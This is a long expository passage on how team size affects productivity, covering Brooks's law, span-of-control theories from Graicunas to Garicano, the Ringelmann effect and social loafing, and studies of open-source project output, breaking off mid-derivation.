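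Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had been added. On these figures, however, five people would finish the remaining work in 1.4 months, or 4.4 months after the start, while the original three would have finished five months after the start. The larger team would still miss the deadline, but by less. To be equally late, it would have to lose another 3 person-months. Brooks said it might lose time because it has to divide the task again among five people, loses some finished work in the process and needs longer to test the result. His conclusion depends on the size of these losses, which he did not estimate.

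In *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), Steve McConnell, a software engineer and author, called the example's month of training "absurdly conservative", since three people could hardly have produced enough in two months for a newcomer to need a month to learn it. That seems right for a small, young project but less so for an old one. According to Smallshire's *Predictive Models of Development Teams*, after 20 years of development a product's current team has written 20 percent of its code. A newcomer to such a product has to learn a great deal that nobody on the team can explain.

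There may also be a limit to how fast a large project can absorb people. O'Reilly's *Notes and References* for Brooks's book includes an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can grow by about 30 percent a year without straining its informal structure. It also includes a warning by F. J. Corbató of MIT that a long project must expect to lose 20 percent of its people a year. At these rates, a project of 100 people would need 50 new people in a year to reach 130, and more than a third of its staff would then have been there for less than a year.

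### Simulations and project records

In the late 1980s Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built a computer simulation of a software project, which they published in full in 1991. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, which describes a later version, explains how the original worked. The original had more than 100 causal links and was based on published findings and interviews with project managers in five organizations. In the simulation, a veteran can complete one task a day and a newcomer half a task, and veterans lose time to training. When the project falls behind, management can hire only as many people as it thinks the veterans can absorb.

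Abdel-Hamid and Madnick found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. Adding them early was much safer, because newcomers slowed the work at first and took weeks to make up for it. The worked example above shows the same pattern, as expected from its similar assumptions.

A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, but this one has been checked more than most. Researchers ran five case studies in organizations that had not supplied the original interviews, and the simulation reproduced familiar patterns such as projects that seem 90 percent finished for a very long time. Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, another simulation study, found that the rates at which people leave, arrive and learn the work can add as much as 40 to 60 percent to a project's cost and duration. Getting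 new people up to speed can therefore be expensive even when no manager is trying to rescue a late project.

Stutzke built a simpler model and compared it with a real project that had fallen behind schedule halfway through. The managers doubled the staff and met the original deadline. One such project is enough to refute the law as a universal statement, but not to estimate how often such rescues succeed. Stutzke left out the extra communication in a larger team because he thought its effect was minor. Brooks replied that neither model included the work of redividing the task, which he had often found considerable.

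McConnell's main objection was that people blame late additions to the team for delays that bad estimates caused. In his typical scenario, the manager of a 12-month project admits in month 11 that it will be late, adds two people and promises delivery in month 14. The software comes out in month 16, and the developers blame Brooks's law. But nobody knows when it would have come out without the newcomers, and the promise of month 14 had no sound basis. McConnell cited a Standish Group survey in which the average business project overran its schedule by 120 percent. With that overrun, a 12-month project takes more than 26 months, so in month 11 it has 15 months to go, which is plenty of time to train someone.

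This point is strong and fits the arithmetic of the four-person team. Managers refuse to add people because they think only three weeks remain, when the project has six months left. McConnell granted that every project reaches a point after which adding people does harm, but argued that it comes later than Brooks implied. He offered no measurements of training time, and he based his claim that the loss is "nothing like" what the law requires on his experience. An article in Communications of the ACM makes a similar argument. It accepts that 36 developers cannot do in a month what three would do in a year, but objects to the general law that people draw from such extreme cases.

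Records of finished projects should be better evidence than individual examples, but they mostly compare large teams with small ones, and few show when people joined. QSM, a consultancy that sells software for estimating projects, examined the projects in its own database that had unusually large teams. On the whole, these projects did not take notably longer than average. Small projects finished slightly faster with a large team, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. The large teams' software had more defects than average. It also cost three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average for one of a million lines.

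If the large teams took about as long as the others, most of the extra cost must have gone to additional people, who saved almost no time. Gunther's curve has a similar flat top. With the coefficients used above, 12 workers and 40 workers both produce about 6.6 times as much as one. But QSM's comparison does not test Brooks's law directly, and QSM concluded that it was "hard to tell" whether adding staff to a late project makes it later. Managers may also have given large teams to the hardest projects, or to those already in trouble, in which case team size did not cause all of the defects and expense.

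Barry Boehm's study of 63 software projects, mostly in aerospace, found a limit on how far people can compress a schedule. The cheapest schedule, in months, was about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months. A project of 1,000 person-months would take 25 months with an average of 40 people. Hardly any project finished in less than three quarters of the time the formula gave, however many people worked on it. In this example, that minimum would be about 19 months. The projects are decades old, and the coefficients surely differ for other kinds of software. Still, one would expect such a limit if sequential steps matter, and it applies to projects that were never late.

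Brooks read several of these studies for the 1995 edition of his book and kept the law as a rule of thumb to stop managers from adding people without thinking. That is a fair use for it, but making predictions with it requires knowing at least how much work remains, how long newcomers take to learn it, and how much output per person the larger team loses.

### Modular design and Conway's law

All of these costs depend on how the work divides. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. A ship's galley and guns are nearly separate in this sense, but its engines and hull are not. People who work on nearly separate parts can make most of their decisions without asking anyone else, so the five-colleague column of the table above is then realistic for a large group.

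Software engineers try to create such parts on purpose. David Parnas, a computer scientist, proposed that each module of a program hide its inner workings behind a fixed interface, a short description of what the module does and how other modules can use it. The programmers of one module then need to know only the interfaces of the others.

Brooks did the opposite on OS/360. He wanted every programmer to see all the material, so each received a copy of the project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. Reading it once, at a minute a page, would have taken more than four working weeks. The workbook did very badly on Simon's test of whether a system saves more attention than it uses. In 1975 Brooks dismissed Parnas's idea as a "recipe for disaster", but twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right.

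Modular design adds a sequential step, because someone has to settle the interfaces before the others can start. In Gunther's formula, it lowers κ but may raise σ. Suppose it cuts κ from 0.002 to 0.0002 and raises σ from 0.05 to 0.08. Ten workers then produce 5.8 times as much as one, down from 6.1, but 40 workers produce 9.0 times as much, up from 6.6. So a small team might reasonably skip formalities that a large one needs.

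A team can avoid much of the initial wait by starting from an existing architecture. Madachy compares building the personnel website from scratch with adapting a ready-made framework that connects to the usual databases. The framework lets more of the design start while others are still defining what the site should do. An off-the-shelf package shortens the wait even more, because choosing it settles most of the functions at once.

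Organizations also tend to divide work along the same lines as they divide people. In his 1968 paper *How Do Committees Invent?*, Melvin Conway argued that any organization that designs a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organization's lines of communication. If the gun and hull departments rarely talk, they will probably settle on a standard mounting that lets each work separately, whether or not it suits the ship. Smallshire quotes this principle as Conway's law and adds the words "integrated over time". An old system may still carry the boundaries of departments that closed years ago.

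A manager can reduce the need for coordination between teams by putting people who work on tightly linked parts into one team and drawing the boundaries where the links are weak. In a new kind of project, the manager has to draw these boundaries at the start, when it is hardest to know where the links are weak. If the manager guesses wrong, two teams will keep needing each other's decisions, and moving the boundary later means dividing the task again, which Brooks counted among the hidden burdens of adding people.

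### The surgical team

Brooks valued unity of design above almost everything else, and believed that it had to come from one mind or a very few minds that agree. This seems to favour small teams of excellent people, but he calculated that such a team would be too slow to build a large system. If ten people were each seven times as productive as an average programmer, and the saving in communication made them another seven times as productive, they would do 10 × 7 × 7 = 490 person-years of ordinary work in a year. OS/360, at 5,000 person-years, would still have taken them about ten years, and might have been obsolete by then.

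Brooks therefore took up a proposal by Harlan Mills, a colleague at IBM, to organize programmers like a surgical team, in which one person operates and the others help. The "surgeon" specifies, designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A "copilot" knows all of the code, discusses the design with the surgeon and can take over if necessary. The other eight members are an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert in the programming language. Software now does much of the work of the clerk and the secretaries.

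On an ordinary team, two programmers who each own half of a program have to negotiate, for instance over whose half gets more memory. The surgeon and copilot on a surgical team do not divide the problem, and if they disagree the surgeon decides. The specialists mostly deal with the surgeon and have little need to confer with one another.

For a large project, Brooks suggested many such teams. Two hundred people form 19,900 possible pairs, but if they work in 20 surgical teams, only the 20 surgeons have to agree on the design, and they form 190 pairs. Brooks thought even that was too many to leave the design to discussion, so he wanted a single system architect above the surgeons to decide what the users would see, while the surgeons decided how to build it. He had seen the problems of working without that separation on OS/360, where 150 people wrote the specifications.

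The book offers little evidence for surgical teams. Brooks cited one small trial, which had gone extremely well, but a single trial with talented people cannot show whether the organization or the talent made the difference. The arrangement also needs a surgeon with great ability and ten years of experience for every ten people, and such people are scarce. The team can design no faster than its surgeon, and questions from nine assistants can overwhelm the surgeon just as they did the manager.

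## Span of control and layers of management

Brooks's plan for 200 programmers in 20 surgical teams, with one architect above the surgeons, is a small hierarchy. The architect directs 20 surgeons and each surgeon directs nine assistants, so the 201 people need 200 reporting links, compared with 20,100 possible pairs. Any hierarchy of n people has n − 1 reporting links, because everyone except the person at the top reports to one superior. A hierarchy of 1,000 people therefore has 999 links, compared with 499,500 possible pairs.

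In return, the organization has to pay managers, who mostly supervise work instead of doing it. Messages between branches also pass through several other people, who delay them and may change them. The number of managers and the number of people a message passes through both depend on the span of control, which is the number of subordinates who report directly to one manager. If every manager has span s, N workers need (N − 1)/(s − 1) managers. For 4,096 workers, the choice looks like this.

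| Span of control | Layers of managers | Managers | Links between workers in different main branches | Manager's hours per subordinate in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 8 | 5 |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 6 | 2.5 |

Wide spans save salaries and shorten the route a message takes, but they leave each manager less time for each subordinate.

### Graicunas's count of relationships

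In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to show mathematically why a manager should have few subordinates. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted his article. Graicunas thought managers underestimated their burden because they counted only the people who reported to them and forgot the relationships among those people.

If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, there are six relationships by Graicunas's count. Tom can talk to each of them alone, which gives two "direct single" relationships. He can also talk to Dick with Harry present, or to Harry with Dick present. Graicunas counted these as two "direct group" relationships, because people behave differently in company. The last two are "cross" relationships, what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which Tom has to bear in mind when he gives them a joint task.

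With n subordinates there are n direct single relationships and n(n − 1) cross relationships. The other n − 1 people can form 2^(n−1) − 1 different groups around any one subordinate, so there are n(2^(n−1) − 1) direct group relationships. Added together, they come to

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

| Subordinates | Direct single | Cross | Direct group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
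| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

Adding a fifth subordinate raises the total number of relationships by 127 percent but the number of subordinates by only 25 percent. Graicunas put the gain in working capacity at 20 percent, which is correct if the manager counts as a worker. He concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four.

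The formula counts possible relationships, few of which ever take up a manager's time. A manager with 12 subordinates who works 2,000 hours a year would have less than five minutes for each of the 24,708 relationships. Almost all of them involve groups that will never meet. Graicunas also gave a lower count, which includes each group and each pair only once. By that count there are 21 relationships for four subordinates, 41 for five and 78 for six. He preferred the higher count as "probably safest" because he had no way to weigh one kind of relationship against another.

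Neither count sets a limit by itself. Graicunas got one by assuming that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 direct group relationships. Four subordinates generate exactly those numbers, so his limit of four was built into the assumption.

His formula is less useful than the exception he allowed, which is that a manager can supervise more people if their work doesn't bring them into contact with one another, as with routine jobs or a company's distant branches. For example, the general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. On this view, the right span depends on how much the subordinates' work depends on one another's, which the formula leaves out.

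### Urwick's rule and Simon's criticism

Lyndall Urwick, the British management consultant who co-edited the 1937 volume, held that nobody can directly supervise more than five, or at most six, subordinates whose work interlocks. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) exempts the lowest level of supervision from this limit, because groups of workers there repeat one operation and managers can control the work through each person's output figures. Above that level, according to the article, businesses had often ignored the limit, with disastrous results.

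The evidence behind such rules was mostly experience. Graicunas quoted Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, who wrote in 1921 that an average brain can handle three to six others. Hamilton recommended groups of three near the top and six near the bottom. He described a politician in charge of munitions who gave 17 subordinate chiefs direct access to himself and nearly died of overwork. Graicunas also cited a dinner conversation from 1922, in which the president of General Electric said that eight or nine people reported to him and that he planned to cut that number to four or five.

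Graicunas had a plausible explanation for why managers so often ended up with so many direct reports. Subordinates want to report to the top because it gives them status, and superiors gain prestige by taking on more departments. Anyone who proposes reducing the number seems to be questioning the boss's competence.

In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) objected that administrative principles resemble proverbs, because almost every one has an equally plausible principle that recommends the opposite. Administrators believed in narrow spans of control, but they also believed that a matter should pass through as few levels as possible before someone acts on it. A large organization cannot have both.

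He illustrated the conflict with two proposals for a small health department, each of which sounds sensible on its own. In the first, all eleven employees report to the health officer, who therefore spends too much time on details such as clinic treatments. The proposed remedy is to put a medical officer, a chief inspector and a head nurse between him and the others. In the second, these supervisors already exist, and the complaint is that approvals take too long and the best-trained staff are busy with administration. The proposed remedy is to send the chief inspector and head nurse back to inspecting and nursing, and have nine people report to the health officer.

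Simon accepted that a manager with too many subordinates loses control over them. But if spans are narrow, any question between two units has to go up to a shared superior, and the answer has to come back down as an order. The best span must lie somewhere in between. Advocates of narrow spans had suggested "three, five, even eleven" subordinates, and Simon complained that they had never explained how they chose these numbers.

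### Williamson's model of control loss

To find the best point, one needs to know how much is lost by adding a layer. The economist Oliver Williamson proposed a way to calculate this in 1967. His model uses α (alpha) for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. The rest is control loss. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes the model at length.

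Williamson took the idea partly from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass texts and drawings along a chain. In one experiment, 18 people redrew an owl, each working from the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, yet the participants often believed they had passed on everything important.

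Managers also lose information by leaving it out. A chief executive who is already fully occupied can learn about a new division only by knowing less about the old ones, and then gives each division less detailed orders. Williamson pointed out that both losses occur even if every subordinate shares the superior's goals exactly, though conflicting goals make them worse.

If each layer passes on the same fraction α, and the layers don't correct one another's mistakes, then k layers below the top the fraction that survives is α^k. With span s, there are s^k workers at that depth, so their useful output is

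output = (αs)^k

in units of what one worker would produce with perfect instructions. Let α = 0.9 and s = 7. Four layers down there are 7^4 = 2,401 workers, and 0.9^4 ≈ 66 percent of the leader's intent reaches them. They do the work of 6.3^4 ≈ 1,575 perfectly directed workers.

The size exponent follows from the same two numbers:

λ = 1 + ln α / ln s

The exponent here is 1 − 0.105/1.946 ≈ 0.95, so ten times the workers produce about 8.8 times the output. This is a mild loss compared with Gunther's curve, on which output eventually falls. But the exponent doesn't include the managers' salaries, and the 2,401 workers need 400 managers.

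Williamson did include salaries. Suppose each worker earns 1, managers at each level earn 1.3 times as much as the people directly below them, and a unit of output is worth 2 after other costs.

| Layers below the top | Workers | Value of output | Salaries | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 79.4 | 59.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 343 | 500.1 | 420.7 | 79.4 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 3,150.6 | 2,947.9 | 202.7 |
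| 5 | 16,807 | 19,848.7 | 20,639.3 | −790.6 |

The firm does best with four layers, and a fifth turns its profit into a loss. Williamson proved that such a best size exists as long as α is below 1, but the size is extremely sensitive to α. If each layer passed on 95 percent instead of 90, the best firm in this example would have nine layers and about 40 million workers, far more than any company employs. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect a limit, but finding that limit requires a precise measurement of α.

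The model can also show when a flatter organization is better. Replacing every two layers of span seven with one layer of span 49 would leave the same 2,401 workers with 50 managers instead of 400. A manager with 49 subordinates would have less time for each, so α would presumably fall. As long as α stayed above 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the flatter firm would produce more and pay fewer managers. In one version of the model, Williamson let α depend on the span.

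In 1980 the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disputed the assumption that errors build up, arguing that a firm with effective monitoring could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, saying that no copy can be more faithful than its original.

Unlike the people who redrew Bartlett's owl, a subordinate who receives a strange order can ask about it, or compare it with a written version that came straight from the top. The OS/360 workbook, for example, went directly to its readers, so no chain of managers could garble it. An organization can often reduce distortion this way if its members have time to read. Distortion in reports going up is harder to fix, because a chief executive can't read what 2,401 people write.

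Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn went further than Williamson and argued that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. In their simulation, a boss who is slightly misinformed asks slightly wrong questions, receives worse answers, and gives worse orders. Control collapsed at unpredictable moments in eight of ten 100-decision runs, and in the other two when they were run longer.

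But the collapse depends on the assumption that answers get worse more than proportionally as questions get worse, which the simulation represents by raising the quality of the question to the power 1.2. In an earlier version, where the quality of answers was simply proportional to the quality of questions, control fluctuated but never collapsed. Bartlett's experiments and later ones give the change some support, since people distort material more when it makes less sense to them, but they don't establish the number 1.2. The simulation also has no outside auditor or angry customer to tell the boss that something is wrong.

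### Radner's model of delay

A hierarchy takes time to process information even when it passes on every message accurately. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modeled managers as processors with limited capacity and judged an organization by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn incoming information into a decision.

*The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995) describes the model step by step. Suppose a company must add up sales forecasts from 40 branches. A manager can add one figure to a running total in each step. Sending a total to a colleague takes no time, but the colleague needs one step to add it to their own. The same arithmetic applies to any task in which people can combine partial results in any grouping, such as finding the best of 40 projects.

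One manager needs 40 steps. Eight managers can take five figures each and finish them in five steps, which leaves eight subtotals. Four of the managers then pass their subtotals to the other four, who add them in one step. Two more rounds reduce the four subtotals to two and then to one, so the whole job takes 5 + 3 = 8 steps. Twenty managers take two figures each and finish those in two steps. They then need five rounds to go from 20 subtotals to 10, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1, which makes seven steps. When N figures divide evenly among P managers,

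delay = N/P + log₂ P

with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number.

| Managers | Steps until the answer | Speedup | Additions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 47 |
| 20 | 7 | 5.7 | 59 |
| 40 | 7 | 5.7 | 79 |

The first seven extra managers save 32 steps, the next twelve save one, and the last twenty save none. Each extra manager also adds work, because somebody has to read one more subtotal. More managers may still be worthwhile if new problems keep arriving. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* explains that an organization may hire managers to handle a faster flow of tasks as well as to finish each one sooner.

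Delay grows slowly when the staff grows along with the work. Doubling both the managers and the figures they process adds only one step, and a thousandfold increase in both adds about ten. But the delay never stops growing, and the model leaves out misunderstandings, slow messages and conflicting goals.

The fastest networks are hierarchies with an unusual shape. In the example with eight managers, the top manager computes the total after receiving subtotals from three colleagues. The first has added only five branch figures, the second has also added one colleague's subtotal, and the third has combined the results of four people. The top manager therefore has direct subordinates of three different ranks, which is called skip-level reporting. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, adds that every manager in such a hierarchy, including the top one,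 processes the same amount of raw data.

Few companies are organized this way. Radner remarked that AT&T had a name for skip-level reporting but that the practice did not seem widespread. One reason, according to Cukrowski, is that when managers make mistakes or disagree about what they are looking for, speed is no longer the only aim, and different structures suit different decisions.

Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, looked for the spans that minimize the sum of salaries and the cost of delay. They found that spans should widen toward the bottom of the hierarchy, which agrees with General Hamilton's advice about threes and sixes. As delay becomes more costly relative to salaries, the difference between levels shrinks, and if salaries don't matter, spans should be equal at every level.

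Delay is also a reason to let lower levels decide for themselves. Van Zandt describes a company that repeatedly divides a resource among its shops, whose needs keep changing. If a central office does all the calculations for 64 shops, it uses data that are 4 + log₂ 64 = 10 periods old. If eight divisions each allocate the resource among eight shops, the divisions use data only 4 + log₂ 8 = 7 periods old. The central office still divides the resource among the divisions, but its data are now 14 periods old because it must wait for their calculations. The number of operations also rises from 193 to 225.

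So the company uses newer information for decisions within divisions than for decisions between them. In Van Zandt's model, this usually lowers costs and raises the firm's optimal size. That size falls when the shops' needs change faster. If managers cost nothing, the firm has no size limit, although its top office contributes less and less as its information ages.

### Garicano's model of knowledge

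Managers also answer questions their subordinates can't. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model of hierarchy based on this part of the job. In his model, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who has learned to solve rarer ones and passes up whatever is still too hard. The expert at the top therefore spends no time on easy cases, and workers don't have to learn things they would rarely use.

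The span of control follows from how much help workers need. Let p be the share of problems that workers pass up, and h the time a manager spends on each question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. A manager with no spare time can then support

span = 1 / (hp)

workers. If h = 0.2 and workers pass up half of their problems, each worker takes up a tenth of the manager's time, so the span is ten. Halving h would double the span to 20 if nothing else changed. But when asking becomes cheaper, it makes sense for workers to learn less and ask more, which uses up some of the manager's time again.

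Suppose a firm has two layers, workers and managers. Each time a person halves the share of problems they can't solve, the learning uses resources equal to 7 percent of what a worker who solved every problem would produce. The firm chooses how much workers and managers learn to maximize net output per person, counting managers.

| Case | Problems workers pass up | Span of control |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.2, learning costs 7 percent | 39% | 13 |
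| Questions take half the time (h = 0.1) | 70% | 14 |
| Learning costs half as much (3.5 percent) | 22% | 23 |

In this example, easier communication barely widens the span because workers pass up nearly twice as many problems, while knowledge that is easier to acquire widens it a great deal because workers can solve more on their own. Garicano also finds more generally that both changes widen spans, but that easier communication moves decisions up to managers and easier learning moves them down to workers. A company that installs a chat program and one that installs a good searchable manual may both end up with fewer managers, but workers will make fewer decisions with the chat program and more with the manual.

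The example also shows that hierarchy raises net output per person. If everyone worked alone, it would be 0.67 of the output of a worker who solved every problem at no cost. With one manager for every 13 workers, it would be 0.80.

In Garicano's model, there is no control loss, and workers know when they don't know something. But a worker who is confidently wrong doesn't ask for help, so the manager seems to have time for a very wide span while mistakes accumulate. Checking for these mistakes takes time that the model's formula doesn't include.

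### Measured spans

Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf's *The Flattening Firm* examines reporting lines at more than 300 large American companies from 1986 to the late 1990s. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, while the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter.

Going from four subordinates to seven raises the number of relationships from 44 to 490 under Graicunas's formula. Chief executives surely did not become 11 times better at handling relationships in little more than a decade, but they may have delegated more, spent more time with subordinates, or hired people who needed less help. Any of these changes would make a wider span possible. The study covers only the top of very large companies, so it doesn't show that middle managers' spans widened too.

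Newer figures cover more kinds of manager. Gallup, a polling company that also sells advice on management, reported that the average number of people per manager in the United States rose from about 11 in 2024 to about 12 in 2025, twice Urwick's maximum of six. But a few very large teams can raise the average considerably. If nine managers have six subordinates each and a tenth has 66, the average is 12, yet nine of the ten still follow Urwick's rule. Many large teams also do the kind of routine work that he and Graicunas exempted.

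Extreme cases are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on the number of direct reports. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2024 that he had about 60. Graicunas's formula would give him about 35 billion billion relationships. Huang avoids regular one-to-one meetings. An hour a week with each person would take 60 hours, nearly the whole working week of the chief executives Porter and Nohria tracked.

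A manager's week has a fixed number of hours, so the number of people they can supervise depends on how much time each person needs. Someone with 40 hours to spend on supervision can look after four people who need ten hours each, or 40 people who need one. Interdependent work, inexperienced staff and frequent mistakes all raise the hours each person needs, so a rule that suited British generals may not suit a call centre. Surveys of spans record how many people managers have, but not how well they supervise them. The extra person on Gallup's average team could mean that employees need less help than before, or that they are getting too little.

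## How output changes with group size in experiments and real projects

Researchers have measured how output changes with group size in rope pulling, shouting, puzzle solving, disaster mapping, software development and scientific publishing. Their results imply that output grows as group size raised to a power between about 0.1 and 1.3, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted people and output.

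### Pulling, shouting and process loss

Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, made the earliest measurements in the 1880s and published them in 1913. He had men pull on a rope, alone and in groups, while an instrument recorded the force.

| Men pulling | Force per man, compared with one man alone | Total force, in lone pullers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 93% | 1.86 |
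| 4 | 77% | 3.08 |
| 6 | 63% | 3.78 |
| 7 | 56% | 3.92 |
| 8 | 49% | 3.92 |

Each extra man lowered everyone's force by about 7 percentage points, so the eighth added nothing to the total. Eight men together exerted 3.92 times the force of one, which gives a size exponent of ln 3.92 / ln 8 ≈ 0.66. Psychologists now call the fall in output per head the Ringelmann effect. It was weaker in another of his experiments, where students pulled with about 85 kilograms of force alone and 65 kilograms each in groups of seven. They kept 76 percent of their solo force, compared with 56 percent for groups of seven in the table.

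Ringelmann thought most of the loss arose because the men did not pull at exactly the same moment. But a man in a group might also pull less hard because he expects the others to make up for it. In 1972 the American psychologist Ivan Steiner put both possibilities into one formula:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Eight of Ringelmann's men pulling together pulled as hard as 3.92 men pulling alone. Their process loss, the gap between their potential and actual output, was therefore the pull of 4.08 men. Steiner divided process loss into motivation loss and coordination loss, which occurs even when people try their hardest.

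In 1974, Alan Ingham and three colleagues separated the effects of reduced effort and poor coordination. In real groups of six, each person pulled with about 78 percent of their solo force. The researchers then blindfolded one participant and stationed assistants behind him who only pretended to pull. Participants who believed they had several teammates pulled with only about 85 percent of their solo force, even though they had no one to coordinate with. Of the 22 percentage points lost in a real group of six, about 15 therefore came from reduced effort and 7 from poor coordination.

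Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins ran a similar experiment with shouting in 1979. Participants wore blindfolds and headphones so they could not tell whether anyone else was shouting. In real groups of six, each person produced 36 percent as much sound as when shouting alone. People who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them produced 74 percent. Effort fell by about a quarter, and roughly half of the remaining sound was lost because the shouts did not coincide or partly cancelled one another. The researchers called the drop in effort social loafing. In a later experiment, it largely disappeared when people thought the researchers could hear how loud each of them was.

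Only the coordination loss counts as coordination overhead. A study that compares output per head in small and large groups will also count loafing as coordination loss, unless it has a control like Ingham's pretending teammates. These experiments also leave out most of the effort that coordination takes in an office, because people pulling a rope have nothing to divide, explain or check, and they gain nothing from specializing.

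### Groups that solve problems

People solving a puzzle together can correct one another. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) asked students to work out which of ten letters stood for which digit by proposing equations and seeing the answers in letters. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of an equal number of people working alone, but groups of five did not do measurably better than groups of three.

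Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) varied the difficulty of a task while keeping its form the same. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences as well as possible while following rules about who could live near whom. The researchers made the problem more complex by adding students, rooms and rules. They first tested 1,200 people individually, then randomly assigned them to solve similar problems alone or in groups of three.

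On complex problems, the groups were as fast as the fastest individuals and more efficient than the most efficient ones, where efficiency means solution quality divided by time taken. This was not true on simple problems, where process losses outweighed the gains from working together. At intermediate complexity, the gains began to outweigh the losses.

That is good evidence that groups gain more when a problem has many connected parts, but the comparison favours groups because it counts elapsed time rather than total labour. If three people take six minutes together and the fastest individual also takes six, the group has used 18 minutes of labour instead of six. An employer who pays by the hour might still prefer the individual. The experiment also used only one group size, so it can't be used to estimate an exponent for how output changes with group size.

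Andrew Mao, Winter Mason, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts (2016) studied 47 teams of 1 to 32 people recruited online. Each team read Twitter messages posted during a typhoon in the Philippines and mapped the reported damage, as volunteers do after real disasters. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they chose easier and less productive subtasks. They also collaborated more as teams grew. The largest teams outperformed the combined work of the same number of people working independently, and did about as well as a real group of volunteer mappers.

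Independent workers who map the same typhoon will often record the same flooded road, so their combined output grows more slowly than their number. The team had to beat only that combined output, so this result does not mean that 32 people did 32 times as much as one. The study also had few large teams, because its 47 teams were spread over several sizes, and strangers who meet online for a single session have no time to develop routines.

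Two people working together can also be slower than one. In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020) had people classify photographs from automatic cameras in a Mozambican national park. Participants had to say whether each photograph showed an animal, identify the species from 52 options, count the animals, describe what they were doing and look for young.

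All participants first practised alone on about 50 photographs. Some saw only antelopes, which are hard to tell apart, and others saw a mixture of easier animals such as baboons, warthogs and lions. They all then classified antelopes, either alone or in pairs that had to agree on their answers.

By the last third of the test, people working alone classified photographs faster than pairs with the same training. Antelope specialists working alone also improved at naming the species by 40 percent over their practice results, compared with 24 percent for pairs of specialists. A pair with one specialist did name species more accurately than one or two non-specialists, but it did not get significantly more correct answers per minute than one non-specialist, despite using twice the labour.

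The pairs might have improved with more practice, since they were still getting faster at the end. Their work also did not require collaboration, because each photograph was independent of the others. Two people could have taken half of them each and nearly doubled their speed. The rule that they had to agree on every answer created the interdependence. In the dormitory problem, the interdependence came from the task itself, because giving one student a room takes it away from another.

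### The dispute over open-source projects

Laboratory groups are small and short-lived, while open-source software projects can have hundreds of contributors over many years, and their records are public. Developers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes with a name and a date attached.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, used commit records for 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each window with the number of developers who made them. On average, output grew as the number of active developers raised to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as much. For the Apache web server, the exponent was 1.5.

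Almost two years later, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues, also at ETH Zurich, reported the opposite. They studied 58 projects with more than 580,000 commits, all chosen because they had more than 50 contributors. They counted anyone who had committed within the past 295 days as a team member, because developers who stay away longer have less than a 10 percent chance of returning. They measured weekly output by edit distance, the smallest number of characters one has to add, delete or replace to turn the old code into the new code.

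Output per team member fell steeply as teams grew. Maillart and Sornette (2019), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, quote the study's exponents as −0.86 for edit distance and −0.75 for commits. Total output is output per member times the number of members, so its exponents are 1 higher, or only 0.14 and 0.25. Doubling a team raises its output by 10 percent at an exponent of 0.14, compared with 150 percent at Sornette's 4/3.

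In one of two explanations for their result, Sornette and colleagues suggested that commits trigger other commits. For example, one developer might add a function, a second might find a bug in it, and a third might see a new use for it. If each commit triggers about one more on average, activity can grow faster than the number of people.

Their other explanation requires no cooperation at all. A few developers contribute far more than everyone else. Suppose the share of developers who make more than r commits falls as r^(−μ). In a group of c developers, the largest contributor will typically be at the level where only one person is expected, so

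c × r^(−μ) = 1, which gives r = c^(1/μ)

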